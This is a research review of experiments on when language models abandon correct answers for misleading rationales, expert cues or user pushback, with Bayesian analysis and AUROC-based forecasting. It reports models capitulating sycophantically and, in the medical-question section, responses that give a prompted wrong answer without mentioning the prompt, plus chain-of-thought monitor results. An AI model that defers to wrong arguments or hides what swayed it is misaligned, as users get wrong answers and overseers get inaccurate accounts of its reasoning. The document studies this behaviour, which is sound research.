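# Whether Stated Confidence or Source Authority Predicts When a Language Model Accepts Misleading Reasoning

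## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a question after reading everything in the prompt, the text they receive. A prompt often includes more than the question, such as a colleague's opinion that the user pasted in, a web page from a search tool, or another AI system's solution. When one of these additions argues for something false, the model sometimes repeats the false conclusion, even if it answers the question correctly without the addition. How confident the model says it is, or how authoritative the argument's source appears, might help an observer predict when this will happen.

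In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on 300 four-option exam questions that it had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. With nothing added to the prompt, the model got 0.9% of them wrong. Ni then inserted a short note, attributed to a named professor of the question's subject, which stated flatly that a particular wrong option was the answer and included a paragraph arguing for it. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written that paragraph to be as persuasive as possible. When the note came just before the question, Qwen3.5-27B got 89.3% wrong, and almost every wrong answer was the option the note recommended.

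The same problem can occur outside exam questions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested misleading sources on research agents, which search for material and write up conclusions. Across six combinations of agent software and language model, the agents adopted the false conclusion an average of 61.0% of the time when the source looked highly authoritative and 46.2% when it did not.

### Arguments, sources and answers

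A rationale is reasoning offered in support of an answer. A misleading rationale, such as the persuasive paragraph in Ni's note, supports a wrong answer. A source cue is text that identifies who supplied an answer or a rationale, or describes how reliable they are. The professor's name and title are a source cue. Adoption means that the model gives the specific wrong answer the misleading input supports. A flip is any change from the model's first answer, so a model that switches from A to C after reading an argument for B has flipped but has not adopted B.

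Source cues can convey more than whether someone is an expert or a layperson. The test sentences in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) include one in which a professor insists that the answer is B, one in which a professor only hopes that it is B, and one in which a user thinks it is B but admits to getting such things wrong almost every time. Only some of these give a reader any reason to believe B, since a professor's hope that an answer is correct is not evidence that it is.

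A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, whereas a misleading rationale comes from outside the model. The failures in Ni's study occurred even though the prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) likewise found that models built to reason at length were about as susceptible to expert endorsements as other models. Reasoning can also affect confidence. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models grew more confident when they reasoned before answering, especially when their answer was wrong.

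### Whose confidence?

Stated confidence is a model's written rating, in words or as a number, of how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that includes the question and the model's earlier answer and asks for one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Researchers can also measure confidence without prompting for a rating. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher with access to those values can look up the probability of the letter A, for example. This probability may differ from the model's stated confidence.

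Either kind of confidence can be well or badly calibrated. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) describes language models as often "somewhat calibrated" in the probabilities they assign.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence showing which of its answers are wrong. This happens, for example, if it reports 75% confidence in every answer and gets three quarters of them right. Confidence predicts errors only if it tends to be lower when the model fails than when it doesn't, a property that researchers measure with a score called AUROC. That property can be missing even for ordinary mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one DeepSeek configuration had nearly the same average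 confidence on its correct and incorrect answers. Predicting whether a model will adopt misleading reasoning is harder still, because the model states its confidence before it sees the misleading argument.

A speaker's stated confidence is easy to confuse with the model's confidence in its own answer. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this distinction for people who consult a presumed expert. Their trust in the answer depends both on how sure the expert seems and on what they know about the subject themselves. Ni varied only how sure the expert seemed. In one version a professor asserted the answer, and in the other the professor thought it was "probably" the answer but was not sure. The hedge cut the error rate from 89.3% to 70.7% when the note came before the question, and from 78.5% to 30.3% when it came after the options. The questions and argument were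 identical in both versions, so Qwen3.5-27B's prior confidence in its own answers cannot explain the difference. A finding that "confidence" makes models accept misleading reasoning may therefore be about the tone of the note rather than the model's own doubt.

### What a good reasoner would do

Both signals should matter, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to option A and 0.1 to each of options B, C and D. A source says the answer is B. The source is right a fraction $r$ of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options.

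Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance that the source would name B if that option were the true one. This chance is $r$ for B itself and $(1-r)/3$ for each of the others. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to one:

$$P(B \mid \text{source names } B)=\frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r+0.9\,(1-r)/3}$$

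For a source that is right 90% of the time, the top of the fraction is 0.09 and the bottom is 0.12, so B rises from 0.1 to 0.75. The same arithmetic for less reliable sources gives:

| Source is right | A afterwards | B afterwards | C and D afterwards, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 50% of the time | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 20% of the time | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

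Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. A source that is right 20% of the time does worse, so its recommendation of B is slight evidence against B.

B overtakes A when the source's reliability passes 70%, which is the model's starting confidence in A. As long as the other options share the remaining probability equally, a good reasoner should switch exactly when the source's reliability exceeds the reasoner's confidence in its first answer. A less certain model, with 0.4 on A and 0.2 on each of the others, should therefore follow a source that is right half the time, since B ends at 0.43 and A at 0.29.

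A good reasoner will therefore sometimes accept a wrong answer from a source. A source that is 90% accurate is wrong one time in ten, and a model that starts with 0.7 confidence in its own answer should still accept the source's answer in those cases. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, give this caution about their own experiments. They did not tell the models that they had invented the claims, so a model that adopts one is not automatically irrational.

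Ni's result is harder to excuse in this way. Qwen3.5-27B answered about 99% of those questions correctly on its own. If its confidence matched that record, switching would make sense only if the professor's accuracy exceeded a threshold between 97% and 99%, depending on how the remaining 1% of probability was spread across the other answers. The comparison is rough because Ni did not measure stated confidence and the note contained an argument as well as a verdict.

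An argument is also evidence. Under Bayes' rule, its weight depends on how much more often one would meet such an argument for a true answer than for a false one. A modern language model can write a fluent case for any option, so the existence of a fluent case for B is very weak evidence that B is correct. A reader has to check the steps to learn much from it.

### Judging the speaker and judging what is said

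The distinction between weighing a source and checking an argument comes from research on people. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argued that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Source-level vigilance assesses whether an informant is competent on the topic and means to share what she knows. Content-level vigilance checks the message itself against the listener's other beliefs, and can lead the listener to reject a contradiction from even the most trusted friend or accept a valid proof from a liar.

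Their account of what happens when a message contradicts an existing belief closely resembles the table above. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses it. If Gil looks about 22 but says he is 29, the listener accepts the correction, because Gil is an authority on his own age and the first impression was weak. If Lucy says that Gil must be over thirty, and the listener trusts both Lucy and his own eyes, he has to doubt one of them, and it is not obvious which. Ni's experiment tries to put a model in that last position by giving it a question it reliably gets right and a professor who disagrees.

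Sperber and colleagues take from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that someone who presents a logical argument wants the listener to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, rather than out of trust in the speaker. So if a model checked a rationale step by step, the named source should matter much less than it does for a verdict given without reasons.

Kourken Michaelian has challenged the theory's basic claims, and Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defended the view that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on guard. That dispute is about how human communication stays reliable over evolutionary time. Whichever side is right, the distinction between source and content is useful for sorting experiments on language models. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels saying who had written an argument swayed humans' judgments of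 fallacies more than models' judgments, so people are not obviously the better judges. The models' confidence hardly changed with the label, but it was higher than the humans', even for fallacious arguments.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, applied the distinction to six language models and found that a model can be capable of content-level checking and still not do it when it counts. When asked to review a single claim whose margin of error was far too narrow for its sample size, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. The researchers then placed claims with impossible statistics in a workplace chat where four sources disagreed, and asked the models for an estimate. Across three scenarios, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. One scenario used a flaw that the models rarely caught even in isolation, which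 explains some of this influence but not that of the narrow margin of error.

### From a sensible pattern to a forecast

According to Bayes' rule, a model should be more likely to accept reasoning from a more reliable source, and less likely to accept it the more confident the model was beforehand. Real models partly follow this pattern.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city and then read that a fictional language model of stated accuracy preferred the other option. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities rather than from its words. With two options, the confidence level below which the model switches should again equal the adviser's accuracy,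 so 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for advisers who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. When the model could not see its first answer, the observed levels were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. More accurate advisers influenced the model more, and the model was less likely to switch when it was more confident, as Bayes' rule predicts. But opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows, and even an adviser who was right only half the time regularly led it to change its answer.

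A biased model can still be predictable. Gemma's switching rate dropped steeply once its confidence passed the threshold, so an observer who knew the threshold and could read the internal probabilities could predict fairly well when it would switch, at least for questions about latitude. Someone who saw only a stated "Highly likely" could predict this less well.

Source reliability is no easier to read across models. Ravikiran and Vohra told four models that a source who was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted adoption only on questions that the model answered correctly without the cue:

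| Model | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's behavior roughly fits the rule, and Claude's fits it at the top end. GPT-5.4's low, nearly flat line could mean that the model is too sure of its answers to change them or that it ignores the number, and nobody can tell which without a measure of its confidence. Qwen3-32B adopted the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases whether the source was nearly always right or usually wrong, and it is hard to think of any spread of prior confidence that would make this reasonable.

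A model that understands a source cue may not act on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol did so every time, so a comprehension test would have rated them practically equal. But the swap did not change Qwen3.8-27B's choices at all, while it shifted GPT-6 Sol's by the full 100 percentage points.

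An average tendency in the right direction is therefore not enough to forecast what will happen to a particular answer. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer has the model's stated confidence and the label on the source. They need to know whether real models follow the Bayesian pattern closely enough for those two things to predict which answers a misleading rationale will overturn.

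## How acceptance of wrong reasoning is measured and what counts as prediction

To test whether a signal predicts when a model adopts misleading reasoning, researchers must first show that the misleading input changed the model's answer. They must then check whether the signal, measured beforehand, differed between answers that changed and answers that stayed the same.

### A standard trial

In most experiments, researchers ask the model a question, ask it again with misleading input added, and compare the two answers. For each question, Ravikiran and Vohra picked one wrong option at random and used it as the recommended answer in all their misleading prompts. Otherwise, the model might have followed the expert more often than the student only because the expert's wrong answer was more tempting.

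They also ran a filler prompt, which adds only a sentence saying the question came from an evaluation set. Controls like this matter because models change their answers for very little reason. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) told six small models to double-check their answers without suggesting an alternative, and the models dropped 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines of neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%. Without such a control, a researcher who saw 20% of answers change after a misleading note could attribute changes to the note that padding alone would produce.

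Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used an even more closely matched control. They replayed a conversation containing a question, the model's answer, a line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. The control was the same conversation with only the pushback deleted. They measured the effect of the pushback as the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control.

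A flip can also correct a wrong answer. In the arithmetic trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish these behaviors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore uses four flip rates, one for each combination of whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was right. A model can also withdraw its answer without giving another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) excludes these cases from its flip counts, because including them can reverse which of two conditions looks worse.

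### Counting adoption

The neutral-conditioned adoption rate is a fraction:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{number correct without the input and adopted with it}}{\text{number correct without the input}}$$

Both counts leave out trials where the second reply contains no usable answer. The raw adoption rate is the share of all usable replies that match the suggested wrong option. It overstates influence because a model that had already chosen that option will usually repeat it.

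The raw and conditioned rates can differ greatly. Across four kinds of source cue in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, GPT-5.4 had a raw adoption rate of 21.4% and a conditioned rate of 10.1%. It answered 46.0% of the questions correctly without a cue, so in 1,000 trials it would give the suggested answer about 214 times but abandon a correct answer in only about 46 of them. Conditioning can also change how models compare, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower raw rate than GPT-5.4 (20.8%) but a higher conditioned rate (14.2%). Claude's rate is less certain because it gave no usable answer in 11.0% of the cued trials.

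A model can answer a question correctly by guessing. If it guesses among four options and a small change to the prompt makes it guess again, it will pick the suggested wrong option a quarter of the time, even if the suggestion has no influence. If a fifth of the correct answers were guesses like this, they would add 5 percentage points to the adoption rate. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often their filler sentence moved correct answers to the suggested option, so their smallest rates may be little more than this kind of noise. Their rates also rose with difficulty. On English questions, adoption was 6.6% where the other three models all answered correctly and 27.8% where none did. Lucky guesses probably explain some of that increase, though a model with weak grounds for its answer should also be easier to persuade.

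A single starting answer can greatly distort a flip rate, because a model that changes its answer may only be returning to the one it usually gives. Huang and Zhang asked each model about a moral dilemma 21 times and sometimes replayed the conversation from the answer it gave less often. Pushback then moved nine of ten models toward their usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points more than in the control, almost regardless of the pushback's content.

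Stricter entry tests, such as Ni's seven screening runs, reduce the problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps a question only if the model still answers correctly when the options swap places, which removes many answers that depend on a preference for a letter. Even then, a model may flip less only because it initially favored its own answer over the suggested one by a larger margin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* therefore sorts questions into five groups by the size of that margin and compares suggestions within each group.

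### Average effects and forecasts

An adoption rate is an average, so judging a forecast requires a score that compares individual trials. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares a random trial where the model adopted the wrong answer with a random trial where it did not. It is the chance that the signal marks the first as riskier, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

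AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks successes relative to failures. A model that reported 98% confidence before every failure and 99% before every success would score a perfect 1, however poor its calibration. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, chose AUROC partly because it also does not depend on how common failures are.

For a signal with only two values, such as the presence or absence of an expert label, there is a simple formula:

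$$\text{AUROC}=0.5+\frac{(\text{labeled share of failures})-(\text{labeled share of safe trials})}{2}$$

Imagine 100 trials with a label and 100 without. If the label raises adoption from 20% to 23%, there are 43 failures, 23 of them labeled, and 157 safe trials, 77 of them labeled. The table compares this with a much stronger label:

| Adoption without label | Adoption with label | Labeled share of failures | Labeled share of safe trials | AUROC |
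|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 23/43 = 0.53 | 77/157 = 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 12% | 41% | 41/53 = 0.77 | 59/147 = 0.40 | 0.69 |

With enough trials, the first effect would be statistically significant but still almost useless for deciding which answer to check. The second label more than triples adoption, but flagging every labeled trial would catch 41 of the 53 failures and raise 59 false alarms. The label also can't distinguish one labeled trial from another, so if every source in a system carries the same label, the label's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

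In Hu and Qu's experiment, presenting a wrong answer as the view of an expert panel, rather than with no speaker, raised the rate at which models abandoned correct answers from 66.5% to 79.4%. The rate rose in all six models, and after adjusting for other differences, the odds of abandonment were 2.4 times as high with the panel. The two overall abandonment rates give an AUROC of only about 0.58.

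A signal can also be too rare to help much. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested whether language models that judge other models' answers could be argued out of their verdicts. The judges reversed 43% of verdicts where they had initially agreed with one another and 75% where they had disagreed. But they had disagreed on only 17 of 100 cases, so initial disagreement has an AUROC of about 0.59 as a predictor of reversal.

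An AUROC also applies only to the outcome it was computed for. Kumaran asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later to decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted whether the answer was correct with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. In every comparison, the AUROC for predicting the later decision was higher, by 0.05 to 0.26. Confidence ratings that predict ordinary mistakes well therefore may not predict which answers a misleading rationale will overturn.

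### When to ask for confidence

Researchers can ask a model for a confidence rating before its answer, with it, just after it, or after the misleading input. Asking before the answer takes the least computation. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains models to give a rating after about 10 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with hundreds or thousands when the answer comes first. But without this training, the ratings from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters distinguished correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.63.

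Confidence ratings usually predict correctness better after the model has worked through the problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC for predicting its own correctness in mathematics was 0.500 before solving and 0.791 afterwards, though the gains on factual recall were modest. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found generally modest improvements across open and closed models, with the largest in mathematics. The larger gains in mathematics make sense, because a model that hasn't attempted a long calculation has little information about whether it will get the answer right.

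Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers of a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model fixed and asked for confidence again in slightly different words. The rewording alone moved confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers. A system that sent every answer with confidence below 0.8 for checking would have treated those answers differently.

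All of these ratings can serve as forecasts, but only if the model gives them before it sees the misleading input. Suppose a model answers A, reads an argument for B and then reports 95% confidence in B. That rating is about the new answer, and the argument may have produced it. Hu and Qu found that models were usually confident in the wrong answer after switching to it. A rating given afterward might still help detect a failure that has already happened, but it belongs in a different comparison.

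### Confidence scales that bunch at the top

A confidence rating can be collected at the right time and still be uninformative if the model gives nearly the same number every time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions. No threshold can separate those answers, because their ratings are identical.

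This limits AUROC. If a model gives the top rating, 100, to 68% of the answers that will fail and 68% of those that will hold, its AUROC can't exceed 0.55, even if its lower ratings sort the remaining answers perfectly. A bunched scale can still be informative if failures receive the top rating much less often. Dai and Wang reported AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 for ordinary correctness, including 0.79 for Gemini. The Gemini figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% overall, which would cap its AUROC at about 0.57 if all the answers formed one pool. The published figures are averages over three datasets, and only large differences between the datasets could explain the discrepancy.

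Confidence ratings also bunch together in experiments on persuasion. The judges in *Stability vs. Manipulability* were highly confident in all of their verdicts, yet reversed 49% of them under persuasion. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), confidence clustered around 93% to 95% whether answers were right or wrong. The least confident third of the correct answers flipped most often, but only 9.3% of that third flipped, so a low rating was still a poor predictor of a flip. For Gemma 4 31B on one exam benchmark, more than 98% of the numerical ratings were exactly 100, and Kumaran dropped them from the analysis.

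### Two confounds in an "are you sure?" benchmark

Even with a well-timed signal and a suitable score, results can be misleading if the prompts differ in ways the researchers did not intend. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found two such differences in SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in to objections to its answers.

SycEval reported that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer than after it (61.75% versus 56.52% on mathematics problems), and attributed the gap to timing. But an objection that comes first has to propose an answer, since the model hasn't given one yet. At the two mildest of the benchmark's four levels, the later objection proposed no answer and amounted to "I think you are wrong are you sure?" The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of proposing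 an answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a later objection that does name an answer. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's, whether the user was right or wrong. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting earlier, when both objections name one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
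| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing effect reversed in three of the five cases when naming was held constant. This doesn't show how the same correction would change SycEval's published gap, because SycEval tested commercial models while Gupta and colleagues tested small open ones, and because the two stronger levels of objection already named an answer in both conditions.

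The table also mixes good and bad changes. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 29.3% of its correct multiple-choice answers when no alternative was named and 59.2% when a wrong answer was named. Qwen3-4B gave up only 2.0% without a named alternative and 1.0% with one, so its higher agreement came from cases where the user was right.

The other confound was the position of a formatting instruction, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The difference between the models was significant in the main analysis but not after the strictest correction for running many tests. The instruction's wording also changed slightly when it was moved. In a cleaner free-form test, moving a sentence without rewording it made Llama-3.1-8B give way 5.1 points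 less often and made essentially no difference for Qwen3-4B.

Huang and Zhang's results suggest that the form of an objection matters for larger models too. On moral questions, pushback that stated the opposite verdict moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that named no verdict moved it by 4.7. Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, moving 13.1 points when the pushback stated the opposite verdict and 21.7 when the challenge was mild. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. However, the two kinds also differed in ways other than whether they named a verdict.

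Comparisons between source cues can have the same flaw. In Ravikiran and Vohra's English prompts, the expert "chose" an option but the student "guessed" it. If a model adopts the student's option less often, the cause could be the verb, the student's standing, or both.

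## What a wrong rationale adds to a wrong answer

A misleading rationale contains both a wrong answer and an argument for it, so a model that gives that answer may have followed the argument or just the recommendation. The professor in Ni's paper, for example, supplied both. Researchers can separate the two influences by giving a model the same wrong answer with different amounts of support.

### One wrong answer, presented four ways

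Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied debates in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In one experiment, they replaced the debate with a single simulated peer. The prompt listed the correct option as the model's own previous answer, gave the peer's wrong answer and asked the model to answer again. The peer's answer appeared alone, with an assertion that it was correct, with generic text, or with a wrong rationale about the question.

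The generic text could accompany any answer to any question. One sample describes the option as "a reasonable and appropriate choice" that fits the overall context. The specific rationales, which GPT-5.4 wrote, mix true and false steps. In one about GARCH(1,1), a standard statistical model of financial market volatility, the true step is that the model captures the way volatile periods cluster together, and the false step is that it also captures the tendency of price falls to raise later volatility more than price rises do.

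Each figure below is the share of 500 trials, spread over 100 questions, in which the model gave the peer's wrong answer:

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

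All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with the specific rationale than with the generic text, by 9 points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 for Qwen3-Plus. The models therefore responded to more than the answer and the presence of an explanation. Generic text had no consistent effect compared with a plain assertion. It raised GPT-4o's adoption by 13 points, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12 and barely changed Qwen3-Plus's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop is desirable, since a peer with good reasons would probably have given them.

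Length could explain part of the difference, because the specific rationales were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. But the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and that extra length did not raise adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3-Plus. GPT-4o's response to generic text also varied with the materials. In another 500-trial version, generic text raised its adoption only from 63.6% with the bare answer to 65.6%, while the specific rationale raised it to 77.8%.

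The rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to abandon a correct answer. In 193 of the 500 trials, the peer's wrong answer was also the one GPT-4o had originally given, although the prompt listed the correct option as its previous answer. In some trials where GPT-4o appeared to adopt the peer's answer, it may therefore have been returning to its original one, which would inflate its 64.4% rate for a bare answer. The comparison between messages is more reliable because every row uses the same 500 trials.

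In the real debates, a peer's reasoning could be right. Five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered 1,040 exam questions on which they had disagreed. Each copy did so under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer under the first two conditions but adopted a peer's answer once it could read the reasoning. The switch corrected an error in 146 cases, introduced one in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175.

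Seeing their peers' reasoning made the most difference to copies that no peer agreed with. Hao and colleagues looked at copies that had started with the right answer and kept it when they reconsidered by themselves. Of the 98 such copies that no peer agreed with, 68.4% adopted a wrong answer after seeing only their peers' answers, and 95.9% did after seeing the reasoning too. When three of the four peers agreed with the copy, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%.

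### When a bare answer beats fabricated evidence

A study of medical questions seems to point the other way. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a single misleading sentence after the options of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version the sentence was fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, such as a false claim about which duct system drains a particular segment of the liver. In the other it was a bare answer, such as "The correct answer is D." Both versions targeted the same wrong option. The table shows how often each model chose that option:

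| Model | Nothing added | Fabricated evidence | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B) | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The neutral-conditioned adoption rate was also higher for the bare answer than for the evidence, at 66.6% versus 58.2% in R1-14B, 55.5% versus 35.6% in gpt-oss-120b, and 43.5% versus 16.6% in GPT-5.4.

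The two studies made different comparisons. Every message in the peer experiment named the wrong answer, so the experiment measured what a rationale adds to an answer. The medical study measured the effect of evidence in place of a stated answer. Its false claims supported a wrong option without saying it was correct. Some named the diagnosis they favored, while others left the model to infer it. An argument can make a named answer more persuasive even if a named answer is more persuasive than evidence alone. The medical evidence was also only one sentence long, while the peer's rationale ran to several paragraphs.

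The apparent speaker also differed. The peer was an anonymous fellow agent, whereas an unattributed "The correct answer is D" directly below the options could pass for part of the question or a leaked answer key. Some of the medical sentences named a source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when the bare answer was attributed to a clinical guideline, 53 points more often when it had no source, and only 4 points more often when it was attributed to a patient. The questions differed among these groups, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the bare answer's effect seems to have depended on who appeared to be giving it.

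A direct test would present the fabricated evidence and then state the answer it supports. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not include this condition, so their results cannot show whether, in medicine, evidence adds anything to a bare answer.

The gap between the bare answer and the evidence grew from 10.5 points in R1-14B to 27.2 in GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the three models. A knowledgeable model can check a false clinical claim against what it has learned about medicine, which is the content-level vigilance that Sperber and colleagues described. With a bare answer, the model can only compare that answer with its own solution. This could explain why greater ability protected GPT-5.4 better against bad evidence than against a bad answer, but three models are too few to establish this.

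### Influence that leaves no mention

Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined whether a reader could tell from a model's output that the added sentence was there. They used a subset of 1,153 questions on which the sentence had no named source. They had both the chain of thought and the visible response for R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, but only the response for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI does not release its chain of thought. GPT-4.1 judged whether each text mentioned the added sentence, and a human annotator agreed with 97% of its judgments in a sample of 100.

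The chains of thought omitted the sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. The visible responses omitted it far more often, especially when it was a bare answer:

| Model | Responses that omit fabricated evidence | Responses that omit a bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

Among responses that did not mention the prompt's bare recommendation of an answer, 88%, 72% and 61% respectively still gave that answer. Among those that did not mention the fabricated evidence, 9%, 15% and 2% gave the answer it supported. A likely reason is that a model arguing from a false clinical claim usually has to state it, and GPT-4.1 counted any restatement as a mention. A model that gives option D because the prompt recommended it can write an ordinary medical justification for D without mentioning the recommendation.

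Fabricated evidence may also influence the reasoning earlier than a bare answer does. The researchers took 40 of R1-14B's chains of thought that ended in the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, placed the opening part after the original question without the added sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. With fabricated evidence, the typical chain had a 50% chance of leading to the wrong answer about 35% of the way through. With a bare answer, it didn't reach a 50% chance until about 72% of the way through. This fits the idea that evidence changes how the model works through the case, while a bare answer mainly changes its conclusion. But the researchers had no comparison with reasoning produced without an added sentence, which may also settle on an answer late.

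A monitor therefore has much less evidence if it sees only the response. GPT-4.1-mini, which was not given the correct answer or the added sentence, caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the chain of thought, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% of any model's misled answers from the visible responses. Both figures may overstate how well the monitor works, because the researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data.

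### Arguing with a model in conversation

Rebuttals, in which a user disagrees with a model's answer, are a more familiar kind of misleading input. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Their rebuttals used real reasoning from another model that had reached a different answer, rather than deliberately deceptive arguments. About half of the first answers were correct, and in those cases the rebuttal was wrong.

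The formal rebuttals asked the model to assess some reasoning and then choose a final answer. They contained the other model's full reasoning, the same reasoning with half of its sentences missing, or only its answer. The casual rebuttals sounded like remarks from a user. Averaged over the eight models, these are the shares of correct answers that the models gave up for the rebuttal's wrong one:

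| Rebuttal | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% |
| Formal, truncated reasoning | 34.3% |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% |
| A casual remark about where the reasoning went wrong | 38.1% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% |

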